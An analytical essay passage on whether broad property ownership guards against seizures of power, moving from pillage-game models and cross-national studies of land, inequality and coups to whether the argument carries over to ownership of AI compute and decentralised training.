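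When three people divide money by majority vote, equal shares are as unstable as any other division. In any division somebody holds some money, and the other two can vote to take it and split it between them. The problem is worse with 5,000 people, because 4,999 of them would gain by robbing the last one.

This also shows why Wren's limit on landholding stopped falling. In his argument, the majority could only lower a limit that applied to everyone. Once 100,000 men held land at the limit, another cut would have hurt all of them. If the majority could instead choose whose land to take, some of those owners could join the landless and take the estates of the rest, and the process would start again.

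Harrington's claim about the 5,000 holds for general laws. Since they all hold £2,000, a lower limit would take the same amount from each, and none of them would vote for it. But a law that takes land from 2,000 named people, or from everyone of a particular religion, can make the other 3,000 richer. Parliament had recently done something similar by seizing and selling royalists' estates. Equal owners therefore need a rule against singling people out at least as much as they need a limit on land, and someone willing to enforce that rule against a majority.

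### Pillage games

In divide-the-dollar, every person has one vote regardless of wealth. But Harrington thought that wealth itself gave people strength. In *The Art of Law-giving*, he says that a man with £2,000 a year can keep a retinue three times as strong as that of a man with £500. *Pillage and property* (2006), by the economist J. S. Jordan, presents a model in which strength can depend on wealth in this way.

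In what Jordan calls a pillage game, people hold shares of a fixed amount of wealth, there is no government, and any group can rob any weaker group at no cost and with no risk of failure. People who would neither gain nor lose from a robbery stay out of it. Jordan then looks for a stable set, which is a collection of divisions of the wealth such that no robbery leads from one division in the set to another, and any division outside the set can be turned into one inside it by some robbery.

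When a group's power equals its total wealth, the stable divisions are those in which each person holds nothing, everything, or a share obtained by repeated halving, such as a half, a quarter or an eighth. Three people could settle at a half, a quarter and a quarter, but not at a third each.

The halves matter because each winner must at least double what he has when one of these divisions changes to another. Together, the winners therefore gain at least as much as they already held. The losers can't lose more than they held, so the winners can't have been richer than the losers. This means that the winners weren't stronger and couldn't have robbed them.

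Suppose four people each own a quarter of the resources. Two of them are strong enough to rob a third if the fourth stays out of it, but they can then rob the fourth as well. If the fourth foresees this, he sides with the third, and the two robbers can't beat two equally strong opponents. With five equal owners, this protection disappears. Four of them can rob the fifth and end up with a quarter each. That division is stable, so none of the four needs to defend the fifth for fear of being robbed next.

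By this test, Harrington's 5,000 equal owners are not safe from one another. The largest stable number below 5,000 is 4,096, which is two doubled eleven times. So 4,096 owners could rob the other 904 and have about £2,441 a year each, with no further robbery.

Foresight matters much more here than it did for the plotter with a three in five chance. *Pillage and property* shows that a stable set works as a "farsighted core", in which people judge a robbery by its final outcome. This requires everyone to expect the same outcome, including who will be robbed along the way. If the four owners thought the victims would be picked at random, three of them might well rob the fourth, because each would expect a two in three chance of ending up with half of everything. That averages a third, which is more than the quarter he has now.

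The result changes when a group's size matters more than its wealth. In *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, Jordan and Obadia let the larger group win and use wealth only to break ties. With an odd number of people, only one stable set treats everyone alike, the same one as in the ordinary majority game. In each of its divisions, a bare majority shares everything equally and the rest have nothing. If Harrington had 5,001 owners, 2,501 would end up with about £4,000 a year each. With an even number of people, from four upwards, no stable set treats everyone alike. Broad ownership by all is never a stable outcome in this version, which is the closest to Wren's picture of citizens with a vote and a sword.

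These models are better at showing the limits of equality than at predicting behavior. In them, 4,096 equal landowners are safe from one another and one extra heir would upset the balance, but no real society's safety depends on such a count. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (Jordan, 2009) shows that the balance of power is usually too delicate to support every efficient division of wealth, although a looser form of stability, the legitimate set, can support them all. *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) proves that three conditions on power are enough to make the stable set unique for three people, but some games with more players have several stable sets. Jordan's models also leave out the risk of defeat and the damage done by fighting. Real majorities of owners face both, and their possible gain is small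 enough that a modest risk or a good deal of damage can outweigh it.

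## What the record shows about equality, land and coups

Since the 1960s, political scientists have compared dozens of countries at a time to try to find out how often those with widespread property ownership lose their governments to a faction, which Jordan's pillage models can't show. Their answers conflict, partly because they study different events. Some count coups, some follow elected leaders who weaken the checks on their own power, and others ask how dictatorships end. Most also measure income, although the republican argument is about ownership.

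The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 100, when one person has everything. A land Gini normally comes from a farm census and compares the sizes of farms, so it leaves out families with no land. Suppose ten of a district's hundred families own ten hectares each and the other ninety own nothing. The land Gini is 0, but it would be 90 if the landless were included. *Rural Grievances, Landholding Inequality, and Civil Conflict* reports that inequality is associated with more conflict when the landless are counted, a link that earlier cross-national studies had failed to confirm.

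An income Gini is further still from ownership, since incomes can be fairly equal in a country where a few families own every business.

### Land and political violence

*Inequality and Instability* (Russett 1964) compared land inequality, measured by the Gini index, with leadership turnover, violent internal conflicts and the deaths they caused in 47 countries. Countries with less equal land tended to be less stable, but the correlation was weak. Farmland was distributed more equally in Tsarist Russia (a Gini of about 73) and interwar China (about 65) than in most of the 47 countries, yet both had revolutions. Russett also warned that leadership turnover can be a misleading measure of stability, because by that measure the Dominican Republic looked stable for decades under the dictator Rafael Trujillo.

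Jack Nagel, another political scientist, at first failed to reproduce Russett's result. Nagel (1976) traced this to his use of raw death counts, which let a few very violent countries dominate. When he used logarithms instead, the correlation between land inequality and deaths was 0.29 for 1961–65 and 0.20 for 1948–67. Land inequality therefore accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in the first period and 4 per cent in the second (the squares of the correlations).

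The correlations rose to 0.63 and 0.61 when he weighted each land Gini by the share of workers in farming. This adjustment is sensible because land matters less where few people farm. Australia, for example, had very unequal farmland and a stable democracy, but only 14 per cent of its workers were in agriculture. But countries with many farmers are also poor, so the weighted figure may partly measure poverty. Deaths are also a weak measure of coups, because a successful coup may kill nobody.

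### Why the rich might back a coup

The best-known theory of how inequality endangers democracy comes from Carles Boix's *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) and Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In both, poorer voters use elections to tax the rich, and the rich back a coup when they would lose more from the taxes than from a coup.

Imagine a country of 100 people with an average income of £100. Ten rich people earn £550 each and ninety poor people earn £50. The government takes 20 per cent of every income and shares the money equally, so everyone gets £20 back. A rich person's net loss is the tax rate times the gap between his income and the average:

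20% × (£550 − £100) = £90

In a more equal country with the same average, the ten earn £190 and the ninety earn £90. The same tax costs a rich person much less:

20% × (£190 − £100) = £18

If a coup costs each rich person £50 in money and risk, the rich come out ahead in the unequal country but not in the equal one. A poor voter also gains £10 from the tax in the unequal country and only £2 in the equal one, so voters in the unequal country have more reason to demand a higher rate.

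Boix adds that the kind of property matters. Landowners have more to fear from elections than bankers do, because they can't move their estates abroad to escape a tax the way bankers can move money.

This theory supports the claim that broad ownership weakens the motive to seize power, but only for the rich. It leaves out officers who are angry about their budgets or promotions. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that they simplify "rather brutally and heroically".

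Ben Ansell and David Samuels (2015) disagree with the theory about who the opposing sides are. In *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, a preliminary conference paper, they argue that the main struggle is among the rich. Landowners pay little tax under a friendly dictatorship, and they fear that democracy will tax their land and let their workers leave. Factory owners and professionals dislike taxes too, but they want the public works and schools that taxes pay for, and they worry that a dictator will confiscate their wealth. On this view, unequal landownership threatens democracy, while unequal incomes may not, because industrial growth widens income gaps but also creates wealthy people who want elected government.

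### Coups and the collapse of democracies

Houle (2009), in *Inequality and Democracy*, measured inequality by the share of manufacturing income that goes to capital rather than to workers. Between 1960 and 2000, democracies where capital received a larger share were more likely to collapse into dictatorship. Capital's share is a closer measure of ownership than an income Gini, but it doesn't show how many owners there are.

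In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman (2012) reran Houle's analysis with other measures of inequality. Democracies with a higher income Gini were still more likely to break down, but a measure of land inequality had no link to breakdown. Ansell and Samuels instead link democratic collapse to unequal land but not to unequal income. They adjust for the share of people who live in the countryside, which may explain some of the disagreement. The evidence about land, which bears most directly on Harrington's claim, is therefore the least settled.

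Haggard and Kaufman also list 19 democracies that broke down between 1980 and 2000, and rank each one among developing countries on three measures of inequality. Their land measure uses the share of family farms. These are the numbers of breakdowns in each third of the rankings:

| Measure | Most unequal third | Middle third | Most equal third | No data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of manufacturing income | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
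| Income Gini | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Family farms | 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

They observe that few breakdowns happened at the lowest levels of inequality. That is true on the two income measures, but on the land measure nearly half of the ranked breakdowns happened in the most equal third. Six of those eight were in African countries (Burundi, Ghana, Niger, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Uganda). All six countries were very poor, and most had recently had coups. The counts don't give the risk for each group, since they leave out the democracies that survived. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a country of family farms is safe from military coups.

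Haggard and Kaufman then read the history of each breakdown to find out what caused it. Only four of the 19 fit the theory that elites overthrow a government to stop redistribution. In Bolivia in 1980, for example, a right-wing general took power after a leftist won an election. In three others, the plotters appealed to the poor, as Jerry Rawlings did in Ghana in 1981 with the backing of unions and student groups.

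The remaining twelve had little to do with conflict between rich and poor. Thai officers staged their 1991 coup partly because the elected assembly wanted more control over military spending. Nigeria's army took over in 1983 after oil revenue collapsed and the parties fought a blatantly corrupt election. The theory does better in a second dataset, where it fits eight of 20 breakdowns, but half of the 20 still involved no conflict over redistribution.

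Thirteen of the 19 countries had already had a coup in the previous ten years, and their average income was only $980 a person. An army's habit of staging coups and a country's poverty may therefore matter more than how evenly people hold property. But poverty could itself result from inequality, as Haggard and Kaufman suggest, so these figures don't rule out inequality as a cause.

Inequality might also make coups easier to stage. Rulers who fear their officers often split the army into rival forces or keep it weak, which political scientists call coup-proofing. Houle (2016), in *Why class inequality breeds coups but not civil wars*, argues that rulers do less of this in unequal societies. Presumably they want an army strong enough to hold down the poor. A stronger army is better placed to seize power, but it is also better at defeating rebels, which is why he expects inequality to have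 no clear effect on civil war.

According to *Policy Change and Coups* (2015), the risk of a coup rises considerably when policy changes sharply in a country with unequal incomes, because the members of the elite who lose from the change try to reverse it. A sudden attempt to spread property is therefore dangerous in the countries where ownership is most concentrated.

*Rethinking Coup Risk* (2018) covers 44 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2000 and finds that governments with policies favourable to rural elites faced a lower risk of coups. A ruler may therefore be able to reduce that risk by favouring a few powerful landholders, without distributing land more broadly. In *Ethnic inequality and coups in sub-Saharan Africa*, Houle and Bodea (2017) argue that coups are more likely when incomes differ widely between ethnic groups but are similar within each group. If so, equality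 within a group could make it easier for its members to act together against everyone else.

### Self-coups and slow erosion

President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress in April 1992 and ruled by decree. Haggard and Kaufman count this self-coup among the breakdowns that don't fit the theory. Some business leaders opposed it at first because they feared the economic consequences. The unions and the left opposed it too, but hyperinflation had destroyed their organisations. Most poor Peruvians supported Fujimori, who promised to end the economic crisis and defeat the Shining Path guerrillas. In one survey, almost 76 per cent of low-income respondents backed his plan to change the constitution.

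The strongest evidence that equality protects democracy concerns elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power over several years. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied 92 countries from 1995 to 2020 and identified 23 periods of erosion in 22 of them. A country counted as eroding only if its leader had weakened both the other branches of government and the checks that voters, journalists and civil society provide. Rau and Stokes excluded democracies that fell to coups.

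Their simplest model predicts the chance *p* that a democracy is eroding in a given year from its income Gini after taxes and benefits:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = −4.934 + 0.067 × Gini

Each extra point on the Gini index raises the odds of erosion by about 7 per cent, so a ten-point increase nearly doubles them. The predicted chance of erosion is 4 per cent for Sweden (Gini 26.4 in 2017), 8.4 per cent for the United States (38.4) and 31 per cent for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data.

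Rau and Stokes also tested ownership directly, using the richest people's share of wealth. The top 1 per cent's share predicted erosion slightly better than any other measure of inequality they tried. For many poorer countries, though, researchers estimate wealth shares partly from income data, so the shares are not fully independent evidence. None of these measures shows how many citizens own something productive.

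The link between income inequality and democratic erosion held in more than a hundred variations of the model. It held when Rau and Stokes dropped each case in turn, and when they compared each country only with itself at other times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as a colonial past. But the data include only 23 periods of erosion, which lasted nine years on average, so the 1,922 yearly observations contain much less independent information than 1,922 unrelated observations would. Democracy eroded in Hungary even though incomes there were fairly even by world standards.

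Ansell and Samuels (2018), however, examined over 100 countries since 1960 and found no support for the idea that unequal income, land or wealth lowers the quality of democracy. They assessed the general quality of democratic procedures over a longer period than Rau and Stokes, who looked for leaders who had deliberately weakened those procedures. Schechtl (2025) describes research on inequality and democratic erosion as inconclusive, partly because most of it compares countries and measures income instead of wealth.

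Rau and Stokes think inequality works largely through voters. People who feel left behind lose faith in courts and legislatures and become more hostile to the other party, so they tolerate a leader who attacks those institutions and his opponents. This would explain why equality seems to matter more for slow erosion, which depends on votes, than for coups. Rau and Stokes also found that old democracies were no safer from erosion than young ones, although age had protected democracies against coups.

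### From dictatorship to democracy

Studies of transitions from dictatorship to elections test whether a few owners can keep control of a state. They offer only indirect evidence on the question, because such a transition isn't a seizure of power.

Boix expects dictatorships in equal societies to democratize most readily, because the rich there have little to fear from voters. Acemoglu and Robinson expect democratization to be most likely at middling levels of inequality, because few people demand change in a very equal country and the rich would rather use force in a very unequal one. Houle found that inequality had no overall effect on democratization. *Inequality, Economic Development, and Democratization* finds that inequality helps transitions in middle-income countries and hinders them in rich ones, which is one way to reconcile such results.

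Haggard and Kaufman found that pressure from poorer groups played some part in 55 to 58 per cent of transitions between 1980 and 2000, depending on the dataset. When they removed the doubtful cases, the figure fell to about 30 per cent. Foreign pressure and quarrels within the ruling elite explained many of the others.

Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, adapt Harrington's argument to an industrial economy. In their model, the urban middle class decides whether to rebel against a landowning elite, and its chance of winning rises with its income relative to the elite's. Britain had an income Gini of 51 in 1867, when Parliament extended the vote, because industry had enriched many people who were not landowners. China's was 24 in 1880 because nearly everyone was equally poor, and no such class existed to challenge the rulers. In *Assessing the Relationship between Inequality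 and Democratization*, Ansell and Samuels (2015) use wider data and find, as they expected, that transitions to democracy are more common where income is unequal and less common where land is unequally distributed.

Scheve and Stasavage (2017), in *Wealth Inequality and Democracy*, used land Ginis for up to 82 countries to test whether those with more unequally distributed farmland spend fewer years as democracies. Between 1950 and 1969, each extra Gini point was associated with a one percentage point lower share of years spent as a democracy, a large difference. But that result came from the contrast between Western Europe and North America and the rest of the world, and it disappeared when they compared countries within the same region. From 1990 to 2009, countries with more unequal land were democratic slightly more often, but this difference also disappeared within regions.

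### Which way the cause runs

Even a strong correlation between broad ownership and free government wouldn't show that ownership protects freedom. Free governments might spread property (reverse causation), or another factor, such as wealth or a long peace, might produce both.

Rau and Stokes think it unlikely that democratic erosion caused the inequality in their data. Rafael Correa in Ecuador and Evo Morales in Bolivia weakened democracy while incomes became more equal, which would make the link between inequality and erosion look weaker than it is. Erosion could instead increase inequality in countries where leaders enrich their friends, as in Orbán's Hungary. Researchers writing for the Cato Institute note that billionaires who owe their fortunes to a regime have reason to keep it in place, so concentrated wealth may both result from captured power and help sustain it.

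Land inequality is harder to study statistically because it changes slowly. Scheve and Stasavage report a correlation of 0.90 between countries' land Ginis in about 1950 and about 1990. Researchers who track each country over time therefore have little change to study, while those who compare different countries have trouble separating the effect of land from the countries' other differences. Scheve and Stasavage found no relationship between land inequality and democracy when they looked only at changes within countries.

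When land distribution changed quickly, a dictator was often responsible. In *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), the political scientist Michael Albertus measured how much land Latin American governments redistributed each year from 1930. Scheve and Stasavage calculate from his data that dictatorships redistributed an average of about 1 per cent of the land a year, and democracies 0.38 per cent. In an earlier paper on 1951 to 1990, Albertus also found that authoritarian governments were more likely to redistribute land heavily.

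His explanation is that a ruler breaks up estates when the landowners are outside his coalition and might threaten him. General Juan Velasco took power in Peru in a 1968 coup and began expropriating the great estates the next year. In this case the new government came first and redistributed land to serve its own interests, whereas Harrington thought a new distribution of land would produce a new kind of government. Velasco's government also turned many of the estates into state-supervised cooperatives, which gave the people who worked the land less independence than outright ownership would have.

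*On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022) examines whether a ruler does better to give land to supporters, who then have more to lose from democracy, or to likely opponents, who then have less to gain from it. Either choice could produce a country with many satisfied owners and no free elections. In an earlier theoretical paper, Acemoglu and Robinson similarly concluded that land reform can help either a democracy or a dictatorship to last.

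### Taiwan and South Korea

After losing the Chinese civil war, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government moved to Taiwan in 1949. Its leaders came from the mainland and owned little land on the island, so they could break up the local landlords' holdings without hurting themselves. They cut rents, sold public land to farmers, and in 1953 forced landlords to sell most of their rented rice land, which went to the tenants. Taiwan became a country of small owner-farmers. It stayed under martial law until 1987, and its people first elected a president directly in 1996.

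The Nationalists held the state for four decades, and the new owners did nothing to stop them. The government controlled the fertiliser supply and bought much of the rice, which gave it power over farmers who no longer had landlords. A defender of broad ownership could still call the reform a success at preventing coups, because no faction overthrew the Nationalists during that time.

South Korea is stronger evidence against the argument. In 1950 it began one of the most thorough land reforms in the world, which limited holdings to about three hectares and nearly eliminated tenancy. In 1961 General Park Chung-hee led a few thousand soldiers into Seoul and overthrew an elected government. He carried out a self-coup in 1972, dissolving the legislature and imposing a new constitution. After Park was assassinated in 1979, another general, Chun Doo-hwan, seized control of the army and then the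 state in a second military coup.

Both countries later became stable democracies, and land reform may have helped by removing a landed class that would have resisted democracy. That would support Ansell and Samuels's theory of transitions. But democracy came three or four decades after the reforms, and by then both countries had industrialized and become much richer, so the effect of land reform is hard to isolate. Both governments also carried out their reforms under the threat of communist attack, which gave them a reason to satisfy farmers and an excuse to keep large armies.

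Land reform did not always keep dictators secure, either. South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, began a drastic reform in 1970 and lost the war in 1975. In *The Political Consequences of Land Reform in Southeast Asia*, Wurfel accepts that other causes did more than the reform to bring Thieu down. But he suggests, based on his research on the Philippines, that reform by a conservative dictatorship in a very unequal society tends to cause instability in the long run.

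### France in 1851

Louis-Napoleon's coup of December 1851 is the classic case of small owners accepting a seizure of power. The Revolution had given French peasants secure title to their land. Three weeks after the coup, the government asked all adult men to approve it, and the official result was about 7.4 million votes in favour and 640,000 against. Soldiers had occupied Paris and police had begun arresting opponents, so his real support was lower than the count. But in the free election of 1848 he had won about three-quarters of the vote, much of it from the countryside.

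Karl Marx tried to explain this in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852). Each peasant family grew most of what it ate, he wrote, and dealt more with nature than with other people. Poor roads and poverty kept families apart, and work on a small plot gave them no reason to cooperate. They had the same interests but no national organisation to pursue them. Marx concluded that "they cannot represent themselves, they must be represented", and that they looked for a strong ruler to protect them from other classes.

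Marx directly challenged the claim that owners can resist. He thought the independence that Harrington valued in farmers, who could feed themselves, left them without allies. He also thought this independence was partly an illusion, because mortgages and taxes had made many peasants dependent on moneylenders and the state.

Marx overstated the peasants' passivity, though he acknowledged that some were revolutionary and said that Bonaparte represented the conservative ones. Tens of thousands of people in the villages and small towns of central and southern France took up arms against the coup, in the largest rural uprising of the century. Many of them were small owners, and they rose mainly where secret republican societies had already organised them. The uprising suggests that small owners could act together when they were organised, but the army defeated them within days.

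A follower of Harrington could also deny that France had broad ownership. Scheve and Stasavage report that the richest 1 per cent held 46 per cent of French wealth in 1810, and that this share changed little over the following decades. Many peasants owned plots too small to live on. But this defence makes it harder to explain why France became a lasting republic after 1870 and kept its elections even as the top 1 per cent's share rose to 60 per cent by 1910.

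### Costa Rica and its neighbours

Costa Rica is the favourite example of defenders of broad ownership. Family farms grew much of its coffee in the nineteenth century, and it has held regular elections since 1949 without a successful coup. In El Salvador, by contrast, the government abolished villages' common lands in the 1880s, and large coffee estates took over much of the best land. Soldiers ruled the country for most of the period from 1931 to 1979. In Guatemala, President Jacobo Árbenz began giving unused estate land to peasants in 1952, and a CIA-organised invasion drove him out two years later.

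The contrast fits Boix's theory well. Salvadoran and Guatemalan landowners depended on cheap and often forced labour, so they needed a state that would repress workers. Costa Rican growers had fewer workers to control and could tolerate elections.

The land figures are much less helpful. In Russett's data, Costa Rica had the most unequally held farmland of the five countries, with a land Gini of about 89, compared with 86 in Guatemala, 83 in El Salvador and 76 in Nicaragua and Honduras. The figures leave out the landless, who were very numerous in El Salvador, and count huge cattle ranches that employed few people, so they probably make Costa Rica look more unequal than it was. Still, anyone who relies on land Ginis in other cases can't simply ignore them in this one.

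In *Costa Rica Before Coffee* (1986), the historian Lowell Gudmundson also challenged the national legend that the country began as a society of equal, independent farmers. Even during the coffee boom, small growers had to sell their crop to a few mills, whose owners often lent them money and exported the coffee. The growers owned land, but a small elite controlled the processing and credit that made it profitable, and its members dominated politics.

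Costa Rica also had seizures of power. Its war minister, Federico Tinoco, took over in a coup in 1917. In 1948 Congress annulled a presidential election, and José Figueres led a rebellion that won a short civil war. His junta ruled by decree for eighteen months, abolished the army, and then handed power to the winner of the annulled election.

The abolition of the army is a simpler explanation for what followed. Honduras had weaker landowners than El Salvador or Guatemala, but it kept its army, which removed presidents in 1963, 1972 and 2009.

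## Whether reasoning about land carries over to compute

The studies of coups and democracy measured farmland, income or wealth, not compute. Anyone who applies their results to data centres must assume that owning compute affects politics as owning land did. Harrington did not think every kind of property affected politics as land did.

### Treasure in Holland and Genoa

Harrington thought money, unlike land, lacks the "root or foothold" to support lasting power. He wrote that it might "now and then stir up a Melius or a Manlius", two Romans whom the authorities killed on suspicion of wanting to be king. Spurius Maelius had handed out cheap grain during a famine, and Marcus Manlius had paid poor men's debts. Harrington thought such men almost never succeed.

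Maelius is an awkward example for Harrington. Maelius won his followers by feeding them, which is how Harrington says one man comes to rule others. Harrington also admits that such a man may be dangerous unless the republic has something like Rome's dictator, an official with emergency powers. In the traditional story, a dictator's deputy stabbed Maelius to death, so his failure had little to do with his wealth being in money rather than land.

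Harrington makes an exception for trading states such as Holland and Genoa, where the balance of treasure may determine who holds power, as the balance of land does elsewhere. He doesn't explain the exception, but it follows from his premise about bread, since people who buy their food with the profits of trade depend on whoever controls the trade. By that reasoning, the ownership of compute matters more to politics as more of a country's income comes from compute. Most households still live on wages and pensions. If AI did most of the paid work, a country would be in Genoa's position, and Harrington's rule would apply to compute even though compute doesn't produce food.

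Holland's recent history should have worried him, though, because its merchants had paid for an army they didn't control. The province paid more than half the cost of the Dutch army, and in 1650 it tried to cut the number of troops. William II, who commanded the army, arrested six of the province's leading politicians and sent soldiers to take Amsterdam. The soldiers failed to surprise the city, but it gave in to most of his demands. The province recovered its position only after William died of smallpox that November.

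### Seven watts each

Land suited Harrington's argument for practical reasons. A family could work a small plot by itself and eat what it grew. The plot would still be there for the grandchildren, and nobody at a distance could stop crops from growing on it.

Compute comes in much larger pieces. In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation was Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI owns in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of its computing hardware at about 946 megawatts. Shared equally among some 133 million American households, that comes to:

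946,000,000 watts ÷ 133,000,000 ≈ 7 watts each

A household's share of Colossus 2, about 7 watts, would light one LED bulb. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so that share could plausibly be 5 to 10 watts. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle had overtaken Colossus 2 with about 1,037 megawatts, or just under 8 watts per household.

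None of this is enough for a chip. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, Colossus 2 has 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 440,000 of its GB300s, or about one chip for every 240 households. If the households took turns, each would have a chip for about six minutes a day.

Colossus 2 is only one site, so dividing it gives smaller shares than dividing all of a country's compute would. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) counted computing power equal to about 15.7 million H100 chips across three major families of AI hardware. If American households owned all of it, including the part in other countries, there would be the equivalent of one H100 for every eight or nine households.

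Small shares of compute would be affordable but impossible to use independently. Epoch AI estimates that $30 billion is about enough to build a gigawatt site, which is roughly $225 per household and far less than the price of a farm. Harrington's small farmer could plough without asking anyone, but a household couldn't take home its share of the site, about seven watts or 1/240 of a chip, and could use it only if somebody ran the whole site.

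A share that small doesn't feed its owner either. Suppose a chip rents for $4 an hour, day and night:

$4 × 8,760 hours ÷ 240 ≈ $146 a year

The site must still pay for electricity and staff. The household also needs customers, whereas a farmer could eat a crop he couldn't sell. Compute could support people only if its output became much more valuable or each household owned far more of it. Even then, they would depend on a market or on whoever paid the dividend.

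### Running a model and training one

These difficulties are much smaller for inference than for training. The reason is partly memory. A model consists of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, works out what it takes to train a model with 535 billion of them. Each parameter needs 16 bytes, because the chips must store the number itself, a more precise copy, the latest correction and a running record of earlier corrections:

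535 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 8.6 trillion bytes

Nvidia's B200 chip holds about 200 billion bytes, so training needs at least 44 chips just to store the model. Running the finished model requires storing only its parameters, at 2 bytes each, which fit on six chips.

NVIDIA (2026) describes running what it calls frontier-class models on eight of its DGX Spark machines. NVIDIA sells the machines, so it has a reason to use that label generously, but each one fits on a desk, and a village library could house all eight.

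Inference also divides well because separate copies of a trained model don't have to communicate. A hundred libraries can each run a copy, and if one copy fails, the others keep running. A household that needs AI for only an hour a day can rent that hour from someone else.

During training, all the chips update the same model. Each chip processes a different batch of text and calculates how to adjust the parameters, and the chips combine their adjustments before starting the next batch. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that the usual methods assume delays of a few millionths of a second and links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. A data centre finishes a training step in less than a second, but exchanging adjustments just once over a home internet connection takes tens of minutes for a model with about a billion parameters.

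For a larger model the delay becomes absurd. Epoch AI considers a model with 671 billion parameters that home computers train over ordinary connections, using the simplest method. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the training needs about 235,000 of them:

235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The chips also have to wait for one another, so one failure can stop all of them. Avraham and colleagues report that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. A company can keep spare machines and restart the run, but volunteers who switch their computers off at night would make hardly any progress.

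Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, describes AI infrastructure as "rival in production, non-rival in inference", meaning that people compete for the means of building a model but not for the use of it. This is true of the model file, which anyone who has it can copy, but not of the chips, because a chip answering one person's question can't answer someone else's at full speed. Lovén's more important point is that publishing models openly won't disperse power by itself, since whoever has enough compute to train the next model still decides whether to publish it.

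People who only want to use AI can own enough compute to run it, much as a smallholder can own enough land to farm, but they depend on others for better models.

### Training across scattered sites

Engineers have recently found ways around much of the communication problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company that links its own distant data centres from a community that pools its machines over the internet. The same techniques help both, but linking a company's data centres doesn't change who owns them.

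Google has reported the most polished results. In its method, each site trains its own copy of the model and regularly sends pieces of it to a central program, which merges them and sends back the result without waiting for slow or broken sites. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods could have. In tests on Gemma 4 models, those trained with the new method scored 64.1 per cent on average, and those trained conventionally scored 64.4.

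The method also handles chip failures better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates a system of 2.4 million chips, each of which breaks down about once a year. The system does useful work 40 per cent of the time when all the chips are in one group, and 86 per cent of the time when they are split into 16 groups.

Companies have their own reasons to spread computing across several sites. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* explains that a single location may lack the electricity, cooling or space for the largest systems. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first. Anyone seizing such a system by force would have to take several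 buildings, but whoever controlled the company would still control the whole network.

Volunteers have also made progress. Avraham and colleagues split a model called Pluralis-8B into seven stages. Each volunteer's machine handled one stage, and the system compressed the data passing between stages to about a hundredth of its size. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most with consumer graphics chips. They joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run still achieved 63 per cent of a data centre's efficiency.

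No volunteer ever held the complete model. Avraham and colleagues argue that its value therefore stays with the people who built it, and they call the result "collectively owned". This is about as close as AI training has come to smallholding. But some control remained central, because a single program checked each newcomer's software, decided when it could join and assigned it to a stage.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report that Covenant-72B, a larger model from a similarly open project, scored 67.1 per cent on a widely used test of general knowledge, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Anyone could join the project, but the organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight B200 chips. A server with eight of these chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the participants were more like Harrington's gentlemen than his smallholders.

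All these runs are tiny by frontier standards. A common rule of thumb is that the number of calculations in a training run equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the words and parts of words in the training text). Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that a gigawatt site could use about 3 × 10²⁷ calculations to train one model. The table compares three internet runs with that estimate.

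| Model | Who could join | Smallest contribution | Parameters | Tokens | Share of a gigawatt site's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | A server with several data-centre chips | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 1/50,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | Anyone | A consumer graphics chip | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 1/116,000 |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone | Eight B200 chips | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1/6,300 |

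The gap between internet and frontier training runs has been closing. Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown five-fold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because volunteers would have to assemble an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model of roughly GPT-4's scale in 100 days, which would have been a generation behind the frontier. A run across 10,000 separate machines would also need, by a rough extrapolation, about six times as much computation as a run in a data centre to produce an equally good model.

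Public ownership is another way to spread ownership of a large site without splitting up the machines. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes training a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public computers in the European Union. Citizens own those computers collectively, as they own a motorway, so who controls the computers depends on the institution in charge.

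### Old chips and distant switches

A field that was a thousandth of the county's farmland in 1656 was probably still about a thousandth in 1700. Compute doesn't hold its place like this. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a site that holds the record today will have this fraction of the record in two years:

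1 ÷ 2^(24/7) ≈ 9 per cent

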